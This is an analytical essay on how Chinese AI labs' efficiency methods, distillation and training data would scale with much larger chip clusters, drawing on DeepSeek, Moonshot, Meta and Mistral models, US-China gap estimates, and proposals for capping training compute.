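Many of the methods in a typical Chinese model came from another lab. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024, and Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group later adopted it. Azhar and Petrovic say that labs publish their work and researchers carry knowledge from job to job. They describe ByteDance, the richest of the companies they visited, as the main exception. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports unverified claims from insiders that Moonshot built Kimi 2.5 on DeepSeek-V3's infrastructure and that Zhipu built GLM-5 on V3.2. One insider said that months of experiments could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

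Published research saves a chip-poor lab a lot of experiments. If ten labs each test different ideas and publish the results, all of them learn from ten labs' worth of compute. Methods that DeepSeek has already used in a model of V3's size are also a safer choice for a large cluster than ideas tested only in small models.

But shared methods give little advantage over richer rivals, which can read the same papers. Epoch AI points out that if two labs adopt a method that helps them equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that advances in the US or China quickly reach the other country, and finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that China uses compute more efficiently.

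Chinese labs can also copy American methods, even unpublished ones. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months. Knowing that something works saves a lab much of the search. But Epoch AI notes that the lab still has to work out the details and finish a training run that may take about three months, while its rivals move on. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined.

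A lab that moves from 2,000 chips to 100,000 would therefore keep most of the benefit of shared methods but gain no lead over other labs from them.

### Distillation and the teacher's level

A stronger model's answers can save a lab a great deal of training. In reinforcement learning, a model may have to try a problem many times before it finds a solution that earns a reward. The stronger model provides a worked solution immediately because its developer has already done that search.

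In the simplest form of distillation, the student learns to predict the teacher's output. If the teacher gives each possible next token a probability $p_T$ and the student gives it $p_S$, training minimises

$$-\sum p_T \log p_S$$

which is lowest when $p_S = p_T$. Perfect imitation therefore reproduces the teacher, including its mistakes. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. That 3% does not include the cost of training BERT.

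DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and their test scores show how much of R1's ability each size retains. The tests are AIME and MATH, which are both competition mathematics, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
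| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

None of the student models matches R1 on any of the tests. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold but less than tenfold. If so, distillation alone could explain a two- to fivefold advantage, even if Chinese labs' algorithms are no better.

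Distillation also needs little text. Four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, which is less than 1% of the text DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale since 2024. The agencies said the companies had bought subscriptions to the models in bulk and trained on the outputs, extracting "capabilities worth billions" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). They also said this let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million.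 China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance.

If the accusations are true, part of DeepSeek-V3's ability came from training that an American company had paid for. That would not change the number of chip-hours in the model's final run, which the $5.6 million paid for.

Several analysts think distillation explains only part of the catch-up. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had also found much more efficient forms of attention. Lambert argues that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings. Epoch AI agrees, and expects distillation to narrow the gap, but not close it, for a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute.

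The gain from distillation should shrink as a lab catches up with its teacher. Suppose distillation can multiply a lab's effective compute by four, but only up to the teacher's level. A lab with a tenth of the teacher's effective compute could then perform as if it had four-tenths. With five times as many chips, it would reach half the teacher's level without distillation, which could then at most double its effective compute. With ten times as many, it would match the teacher on its own and gain nothing from distillation.

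A lab can get past this limit in several ways. In mathematics and programming, it can check the teacher's answers and train only on the correct ones, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher usually produces. It can also combine the strengths of several teachers, or start from a distilled model and improve it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute, so a new cluster would make that option more useful. A lab could also train its own larger model and distil it into smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. The small models would still take little compute to train, but the lab would also need the compute to train the teacher.

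Rivals can also cut off the supply. American developers could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.

### Better training text

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most efficiency gains come from better data. In Epoch AI's summary of his case, developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. Millidge also points to the effort that goes into data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

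Patel and Han's experiments support him for small models. Epoch AI has an important doubt, because some statistical studies tried to exclude models trained with distillation or synthetic text and still found very fast progress.

Chip-poor labs are unlikely to lead in purchased data. Chinese AI startups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States, according to Huxiu. Chinese labs can compete more easily by selecting data carefully and by generating synthetic text, which is cheap with a strong open model.

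Whether an efficiency gain from better data carries over to a larger cluster depends on how the lab achieved it. A strict filter loses its value once a long training run has used up the text that passes it. Problems written by experts remain useful, but there are few of them, and they may be too easy for a stronger model to learn from.

Some data gains also apply only to particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with the hardest MATH problems instead of MMLU-Pro, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the spread between models from the same company rose from 41x to 186x. They suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. A lab that measures its efficiency on such a test could expect too much from a larger run, because competition mathematics data may not improve the model's other abilities.

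Synthetic text is the data most likely to benefit from new hardware, because more chips can produce more of it. For a training budget 50 times DeepSeek-V3's, Chinchilla's rule implies a dataset of 105 trillion tokens. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like V3, would need about $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to generate that much text, since each token takes about two operations per active parameter. That is more than twice the compute used to train V3, but only about 5% of the larger budget. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training.

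The quality of that text would still depend on the model that wrote it. A lab that had relied on a rival's model would again be limited by that model, except on tasks where the lab could check the answers.

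## What happened when efficient methods were given more hardware

DeepSeek and Moonshot have both trained much larger models with methods they first developed on limited hardware, and in both cases the larger model was clearly better. The methods therefore don't stop working as soon as compute grows. But these cases don't show how much the methods help at scale, because each lab also changed its data, model design and post-training when it scaled up, and neither has shown what its older methods would have achieved with the same compute. The increases in compute were also small compared with a move from 2,000 chips to 100,000.

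### DeepSeek from V2 to V4

DeepSeek roughly tripled its pre-training compute with each generation. The estimates below use the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token and leave out reinforcement learning and experiments.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
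| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ |

V2 and V3 come closest to showing the same methods at two scales, because V3 kept V2's latent attention and finely divided experts. DeepSeek measured both models' prediction error on the same held-out text, and the error fell about 10%, from 0.606 to 0.548 bits per byte. If the scaling exponent is 0.06 and there is no loss floor, 3.2 times as much compute should reduce the error by only about 7%, and a 10% reduction would need more than five times as much. V3 therefore did somewhat better than extra compute alone would predict. But DeepSeek had also improved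 its training text, and 0.06 is a typical exponent, not one measured on V2.

V4-Pro is harder to judge because DeepSeek changed several things at once. It was the company's first new architecture since V3, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company also switched from AdamW to Muon and more than doubled the training text. The preview used about three times V3's compute and came second among open models on a widely used index, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). The leader was Moonshot's K2.6, which has about two-thirds as many parameters.

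Post-training probably explains much of that result. The finished V4-Pro scored 59.7 on Surge AI's Tuesday Work Index, a test of professional tasks. It scored 10.6 points higher than its preview, more than three times its 3.2-point lead over Kimi K3.

DeepSeek's distance from the American frontier hardly changed over this period. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, puts the company roughly eight months behind when it released R1 in January 2025, and CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind as well. Keeping the lag constant required fast progress, because the frontier had sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. DeepSeek kept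 up with three times the compute and a new set of methods, but it is impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed.

### Moonshot from K2 to K3

Moonshot argues in its K3 report that open models had improved through better post-training while staying at around a trillion parameters, and that they would fall further behind the best closed models unless pre-training was also scaled up, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token as K2. Moonshot did not disclose K3's training data at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, so the table assumes that K3 was trained on as much text as K2. If it was trained on twice as much, its pre-training compute was about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

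Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the new recipe is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. According to arxiviq, the figure comes from scaling curves, so it is close to a compute-equivalent gain. If the gain held in the full run, K3's effective compute was at least eight times K2's on the table's assumption. Slightly more than half of that increase (on a logarithmic scale) would have come from compute and the rest from methods.

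The 2.5x gain includes the effects of a new form of attention, a new way of passing information between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. The extra sparsity probably contributed little. K2 sent each token to 8 of 384 routed experts, and K3 sends each token to 16 of 896, so the share of experts used per token fell only from 2.1% to 1.8%. By Ant Group's formula, that drop should improve efficiency by well under 10%.

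K3 also tests whether a method developed in a small model works in a large one. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot tried its new attention method, Kimi Delta Attention, in a model with 3 billion active parameters in October 2025. K3 has about 35 times as many. Three-quarters of its attention layers use this form of linear attention, and the rest use full attention. MiniMax had abandoned a broadly similar mixture after disappointing results in larger models. K3's results suggest that a better version can work at this size, but Moonshot would need to compare K3 with a version that uses full attention throughout to measure any loss from the mixture.

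Other methods needed replacing. DeepSeek-V3 spreads work evenly across its experts by raising or lowering each one's score by a fixed amount after every step. According to codepointer, with nearly 900 experts, a fixed adjustment either overshoots the right value or takes too long to reach it. Moonshot instead calculates each adjustment from the distribution of scores in the latest batch. It also had to limit the size of the numbers inside the expert layers, which can grow out of control in such a sparse model. A lab that only enlarged an older design might have run into both problems and concluded that the method didn't scale.

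Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* gives K2 an ECI score of 141. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The score rose about 14 points in a year. Mowshowitz notes that K3 falls exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, and doubts that it is much better in practice than expected for a Kimi model of its size.

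A model that stays on the trend doesn't show that multipliers are constant, because the trend follows scores over time and already includes years of growing compute and improving methods. It also doesn't show what K2's recipe would have achieved with K3's compute. K2 answered without a long chain of reasoning, while Moonshot tested K3 at maximum effort. Reinforcement learning had also improved the models between these two releases. For example, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that training on visual problems raised scores on text-only exams such as MMLU-Pro.

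Even without these complications, a threefold increase in compute is too small to distinguish between the main views. If efficiency gains are constant, 3.2 times the compute gives 3.2 times the effective compute. If they grow as Ant Group found for mixture of experts, it gives 3.6 times, and with the illustrative exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, it gives 5.7 times. A change in post-training could easily hide the difference between the first two figures, and perhaps between all three.

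K3 also relied on resources from outside Moonshot. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that Anthropic has accused the company of large-scale distillation and that smuggled Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies. Moonshot also depends on computing power outside China. It raised $2 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), but The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that it had only about 300 employees. Such a small staff makes hiring a less likely explanation for K3's improvement than distillation or access to foreign chips.

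Moonshot used its efficiency gains to build a bigger model, K3, as Amodei had predicted companies would. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with R1, which DeepSeek had sold as a cheap substitute.

### Meta, Mistral and Nvidia

Developers with unrestricted access to chips could provide a better test by running DeepSeek's methods on far more hardware. But in most known cases, they have used about as much compute as DeepSeek did.

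Meta released Llama 4, its first family of mixture-of-experts models, in April 2025, a little over three months after DeepSeek described V3. Like DeepSeek's models, they have a shared expert that processes every token. But Meta sent each token to one large routed expert instead of several small ones, and kept a conventional form of attention. Many users found the models disappointing.

That reaction is weak evidence of how DeepSeek's methods scale. Maverick, the stronger of the two models Meta released, took 2.38 million chip-hours to train on H100s, about 15% fewer than DeepSeek-V3 took on H800s. It was also much more efficient than Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B, which took 13 times as many chip-hours and scored 85.2% on MMLU before post-training, compared with Maverick's 85.5%. Some of that saving came from distillation, because Maverick learned partly from a much larger model, Behemoth,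 and the 2.38 million chip-hours don't include Behemoth's training.

Meta's real attempt at scale was Behemoth, which it trained on 32,000 GPUs with 8-bit arithmetic. The model had 288 billion active parameters. If Meta trained it on the 30 trillion tokens it reported for the Llama 4 family, the training took about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 16 times V3's compute. Meta published some early scores and then postponed the release.

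If Behemoth performed poorly, that would be weak evidence against mixture of experts or 8-bit training. Meta had little time to adapt methods it had just read about, and settings that suit a small training run can ruin a large one. Weak data or post-training could also have hurt the model. Attributing the poor performance to the methods would require a comparison with a dense model that Meta trained with the same compute and data, and Meta published no such comparison.

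The French company Mistral followed DeepSeek's design more closely. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses latent attention and has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200s, about one and a half times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. On LMArena, where users vote between pairs of answers, it started second among open models that don't reason at length. This is good evidence that another company can reproduce the design on better chips, but the cluster was too small to show what happens with 100,000 chips.

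SK Telecom's A.X K2 is a similar case. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, the company used latent attention, chose the number of attention heads partly based on Moonshot's findings, and planned about 70 days of pre-training on 512 B200s. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, that schedule would allow about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than V3 used.

Nvidia has no shortage of chips, yet its Nemotron 3 Ultra doesn't lead the open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares five open models and finds Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ahead of the other four, including Nemotron, on five tests of using tools and completing long tasks. GLM-5.2 and Nemotron have broadly similar numbers of active parameters, between 40 and 55 billion. Nvidia may devote less compute or post-training to its open models than it could, so the gap may reflect its priorities more than its methods.

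Methods have also travelled from Nvidia to China. Nvidia developed LatentMoE, which compresses each token before sending it to the experts, and Moonshot built K3's expert layers on that idea. Halving the width of the data sent to the experts made it practical to have 896 of them. Other American developers have used Chinese models directly. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, Fortune reports. This borrowing in both directions makes it hard to find a recent model whose results reflect only one lab's methods.

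### How far Chinese models are behind

K3 almost caught up with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 57.1 against their 59.9 and 58.9. Just before K3's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder.

Other measures show a larger gap. More than half of the index's weight is on agent tasks and short coding problems, according to scaling01, who prefers the ECI because it accounts for the difficulty of each test. K3 did worse on hard mathematics, for example, where it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The table compares estimates of how far behind the American frontier the Chinese models were in time.

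| Estimate | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, for DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 8 |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | about 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, narrow cyber tasks | before K3 | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 a year earlier) |
| scaling01, K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Mowshowitz, K3 overall | July 2026 | at least 4, probably 6 |
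| Ryan Greenblatt, K3's pre-training only | July 2026 | about 8 |

The last row is the most relevant to efficiency gains in pre-training. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged K3's pre-training to be about halfway between that of two older Claude models. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot's post-training is closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. If both are right, the overall gap understates how far behind Chinese pre-training is.

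A major Chinese release narrows the gap only temporarily, so scaling01 also fits trend lines, which put the July gap at 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. If those trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year, compared with 25 for Anthropic, or 18.1 if its restricted model Mythos Preview is excluded.

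By October, the leading Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals, the smallest gap on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A gap in test scores doesn't convert neatly into months or compute, because a few points can take much longer to gain near the top of a test than lower down. The July figures may understate the gap at the end of the year, because OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 and have released newer models since.

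In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argued that the gap between Chinese and American models reflects both what China produces with domestic compute, talent and data and what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models. They want to know how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. The distinction between domestic and American sources of capability also matters for a lab that gets a new cluster.

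### What the labs say is holding them back

Chinese developers mostly blame a shortage of compute. Chi and Xu report that on 6 December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. He evidently thought the 55-fold rise in efficiency from M4's redesign had not made up for the missing chips. A founder has reasons to blame hardware for a model's weaknesses, but Yan was also unusually critical of a product his company had just launched.

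Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would make forecasts based on its past progress unreliable, such as scaling01's trend line, which put Moonshot at the level of Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from early November to late February.

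Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times' sources say American safeguards against distillation have helped to delay it and the new limits on remote computing could push it into 2027. In the meantime, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets this model match others three or four times as large. Even if that is true, the company still wanted the larger model, and presumably expected its methods to keep producing gains with more compute.

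Some Chinese developers have large clusters of domestic chips. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators in June. Of these cases, it is the closest to a 100,000-chip cluster in number of chips, but each chip is probably much slower than an H200. China Telecom used 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips to train Xing4.1-Preview, a model with about 17 billion active parameters. Chi and Xu report that adapting the model and software to the chips raised training speed by 15 to 30%. Neither company has published results from the same recipe at a much smaller scale for comparison.

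Yan said that MiniMax would soon release a stronger version of M4. If the company keeps the design and data the same and mainly adds compute, comparing the two versions would test its methods better than any of the releases so far.

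## Does scale-dependence make the jump after new hardware smaller or larger?

When a chip-poor lab gets a large cluster, it gains more from methods whose benefit grows with compute. Researchers usually treat this scale-dependence as a disadvantage for chip-poor labs, because such methods help them less than they help rivals with more compute. How well a lab does after getting the cluster depends on whether its methods become more or less useful as compute grows, and on which other labs have them.

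### The lab's jump and its advantage over rivals

Let $g(C)$ be a method's compute-equivalent gain when the lab itself spends $C$ FLOP, so that the lab's effective compute is $C\,g(C)$. If new hardware multiplies its training compute by $H$, its effective compute rises by a factor of

$$\frac{HC\,g(HC)}{C\,g(C)} = H\,\frac{g(HC)}{g(C)}$$

This factor is the lab's jump. The lab's advantage is how many times more effective compute it then has than a rival with the same hardware. The advantage is $g(HC)$ if the rival lacks the method, and there is no advantage if the rival has it too.

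Suppose a lab's largest training run grows 20-fold, from $10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the lab has a private method that gave a gain of 3 at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Change in the gain with each tenfold rise in compute | Gain before the new hardware | Jump | Advantage over a rival without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3x | 20x | 3x |
| Multiplied by 0.7 | 2.1x | about 13x | about 1.3x |
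| Multiplied by 1.4 | 4.2x | about 31x | about 6.5x |

These cases are illustrations, not estimates for any real method. A growth factor of 1.4 is plausible because it falls between the factor of about 1.26 that Ant Group's formula gives for mixture of experts and the factor of about 2.4 that the MIT exponents imply for the transformer over the LSTM.

The advantage varies more across the three cases than the jump does. If better methods raise effective compute 3x a year, an advantage of 1.3x equals about three months of progress, 3x equals a year and 6.5x about 20 months. With a scaling exponent of 0.06, the three jumps would cut the part of the loss above the floor by 14%, 16% and 19%.

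A shrinking gain can reduce the jump only so much, because a lab that kept testing the method against the older one would switch back once it stopped helping. In the second case, that happens at about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If the gain had vanished by $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the jump would still be 20 divided by 2.1, or 9.5x.

A constant multiplier that the lab already uses raises its effective compute by the same factor before and after new hardware arrives, so the proportional jump doesn't change. With a constant gain of 3, effective compute goes from $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Without the method it would go from $10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is also a 20-fold increase. This matters for the Brookings argument that China will one day combine efficient methods with plentiful chips. If the gains are constant, the models Chinese labs release today already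 reflect them, and new chips would add only the increase in hardware compute.

A lab can benefit from a published method whose gain grows with scale, such as Chinchilla's rule, as soon as the hardware arrives, even if it has never used the method before. Suppose the method in the third case is public and the lab starts using it only when the chips come. Its effective compute then rises 130-fold instead of 31-fold, but only because it started from a lower level, and it ends at the same level as a lab that had used the method all along.

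Scale-dependence also changes how far behind the lab is while it waits. Suppose a rival with more chips already trains with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and both labs have the method. In the third case, the rival has 31 times as much effective compute as the chip-poor lab, although it has only 20 times as much hardware. When the lab gets the same hardware, it makes up the 31-fold difference. Gains that grow with scale therefore increase both the damage an export control does while it lasts and the value of lifting it, by the same factor.

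### Methods that more compute unlocks

In these cases the lab has the same methods before and after the chips arrive, but a larger cluster could also change which methods researchers find. Forethought compares two views of this. In one, most gains are scale-invariant, so the pool of possible improvements doesn't depend on the size of training runs. More compute lets researchers run more experiments, but larger experiments don't make a good method easier to recognise. A method worth 3x today would also be worth 3x if found two years later.

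If most gains depend on scale, larger training runs "unlock" new pools of methods, which researchers then gradually explore. In Forethought's illustration, a method worth 3x today might be worth 100x by the time someone finds it. To grow that much over six tenfold increases in compute, the gain would have to multiply by about 1.8 with each increase. That is faster than the estimated growth for mixture of experts but slower than the growth in the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

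Better algorithms would also be easier to discover at high compute, because larger gains are easier to see. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM by 100x, rather than the 1,000x of a well-built one, and the difference would be obvious. Researchers with more compute would need less skill at judging which ideas are promising.

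This argument applies best to methods with large gains. An improvement that grows from 3% to 5% is still hard to distinguish from the random difference between two runs. Someone also has to think of a method before a larger gain can make it easier to notice, and a lab can run fewer experiments if each is large enough to show the full gain. Still, the argument is encouraging for a lab that gets its cluster late, because it can test ideas at a scale where the important ones stand out, while a chip-poor lab may see nothing remarkable in the same ideas.

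After the jump, the lab's compute might stay the same for years. Forethought thinks scale-dependence could lower or raise the expected rate of progress then. The historical record suggests a lower rate, because much of the past improvement came from growing compute. But that record provides little evidence about methods that require a much larger cluster. If training runs reached $10^{32}$ FLOP and then stopped growing, researchers might find many methods that were out of reach at $10^{27}$.

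Forethought's support for the faster case is mostly analogy. It notes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations that no other primate can, and that organising 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organising ten. Neither comparison is evidence of how many training methods remain to be found, and Forethought calls the question uncertain.

### Caps on training and limits on research

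Forethought concludes that restrictions on algorithm research are less necessary than people had thought if a cap limits the size of training runs, and less likely to work if the runs keep growing.

The case with a cap concerns the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

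Their proposal would also prohibit research aimed at more capable general AI, although they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". One of their reasons is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which also shrinks the size of cluster that inspectors must watch. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below a single H100 after about two and a half years. If the compute needed instead halved every 13 months, as in Forethought's calculation for small training runs, this would take more than four years.

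Slower progress under a cap would give governments more time, which weakens the case for banning research. But Scher and colleagues give two other reasons for a ban that don't depend on the average rate of progress. A single discovery as important as the transformer could make the cap too loose with little warning, and researchers might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute. If Forethought is right, a discovery like the transformer is less likely to have its full effect under the cap, but both would still be possible. A cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would also leave room for many methods that already work well at that size.

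*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers separate support for the idea that limiting compute also slows algorithmic progress. The paper is about the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In its model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so the growth rate of this time horizon is proportional to that of compute. The experimental evidence is limited, and the model assumes that software alone won't cause a runaway acceleration. The model also deals with slower growth in compute, whereas a cap on single runs could still let labs run more and more small experiments.

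Forethought discusses *AI 2040*, a plan that would let the largest training runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. Each tenfold increase would make scale-dependent methods more obvious and unlock new ones. Existing methods would also improve. A gain that grows by a factor of 1.4 with each tenfold increase would be 7.5 times as large after all six increases.

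*AI 2040* partly anticipates this, because its plan would steer companies towards methods that spread less easily, including scale-dependent ones. A secret project with few chips could gain little from scale-dependent methods. But if all research were public, as the plan proposes, the project could use them all as soon as it obtained a large cluster, like the lab that waits for its chips before adopting Chinchilla's rule.

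Forethought says it has moderate evidence that restrictions on algorithms will fail if compute keeps growing. Most of that evidence concerns pre-training, so the conclusion would be weaker if reinforcement learning and other post-training methods turned out to work about equally well at every scale.

### How long a late arrival would need

An export control resembles a cap that applies only to some labs. While a chip-poor lab waits, its rivals keep looking for methods that work at large scale. When its chips arrive, the lab can use any methods the rivals have published, but it has to rediscover the ones they kept secret. In the third case, a rival's secret method would leave the lab 6.5x behind in effective compute, even with equal hardware.

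Leading labs have become more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that these labs' advances now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

Past imitations suggest a capable lab can reproduce a known breakthrough within a year. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seven months after its release. Like the labs that copied OpenAI's o1, the team knew the goal was achievable and had a rough idea of what success looked like. Outsiders have much less information about a secret pre-training method, because they see only a good model, whose quality could also come from better data or more compute.

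A rough calculation gives a similar time for a single method with a large gain. If the lab's full training run takes three months, a test with 1% of the compute takes about 22 hours, so the new cluster can test about 100 ideas in three months. In the third case, the method's gain would be about 3.3x at the size of these tests, which is large enough to detect easily. If the right idea is among the first 100, the lab needs three months to find it and three more to train its model. If the lab has to test 300 ideas, the total is a year.

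Many small improvements would take longer to recover. About 38 gains of 5% also multiply to 6.5x, if they don't overlap. If chance differences between runs are equivalent to about a 10% difference in compute, the lab would need around 16 tests to detect each gain with reasonable confidence. That comes to about 600 tests, or a year and a half of the cluster's time, even if every idea the lab tried worked. The lab could use smaller tests, but would then risk choosing methods that fail at full scale.

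The small gap between open and closed models might suggest there is little to recover. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", because open models are close behind despite being trained with less compute and worse data.

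That inference is weaker for methods that need a large cluster. Open developers may have kept up partly through distillation, which doesn't reveal the stronger model's training methods. Most of them also haven't trained at the largest scales, so their success is little evidence about methods that help only at those scales. A newcomer could therefore match most of its rivals' test scores and still lack some of their best methods.

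How well a lab can keep a method secret depends on the kind of method. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that valuable ideas are often compact and easy to pass on. It identifies 44 ways such ideas can get out, and the experts consulted for it thought that even weak adversaries could exploit human contacts and careless procedures. Dozens of small adjustments are harder to carry out of a company than one large idea, which can leak in a single conversation, and such adjustments also take the longest to rediscover.

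Strong secrecy burdens the lab that practises it, since the highest levels of protection in the RAND report involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. At lower levels of protection, a newcomer can still learn a lot by hiring. But Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power, so a Chinese lab would have to raise its pay considerably to attract them.

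New hardware could also make the chip-poor lab more secretive. In the third case, its private method gives a 4.2x efficiency gain before the chips arrive and 6.5x afterwards, and publishing the method would let any rival with a similar cluster get the same gain.
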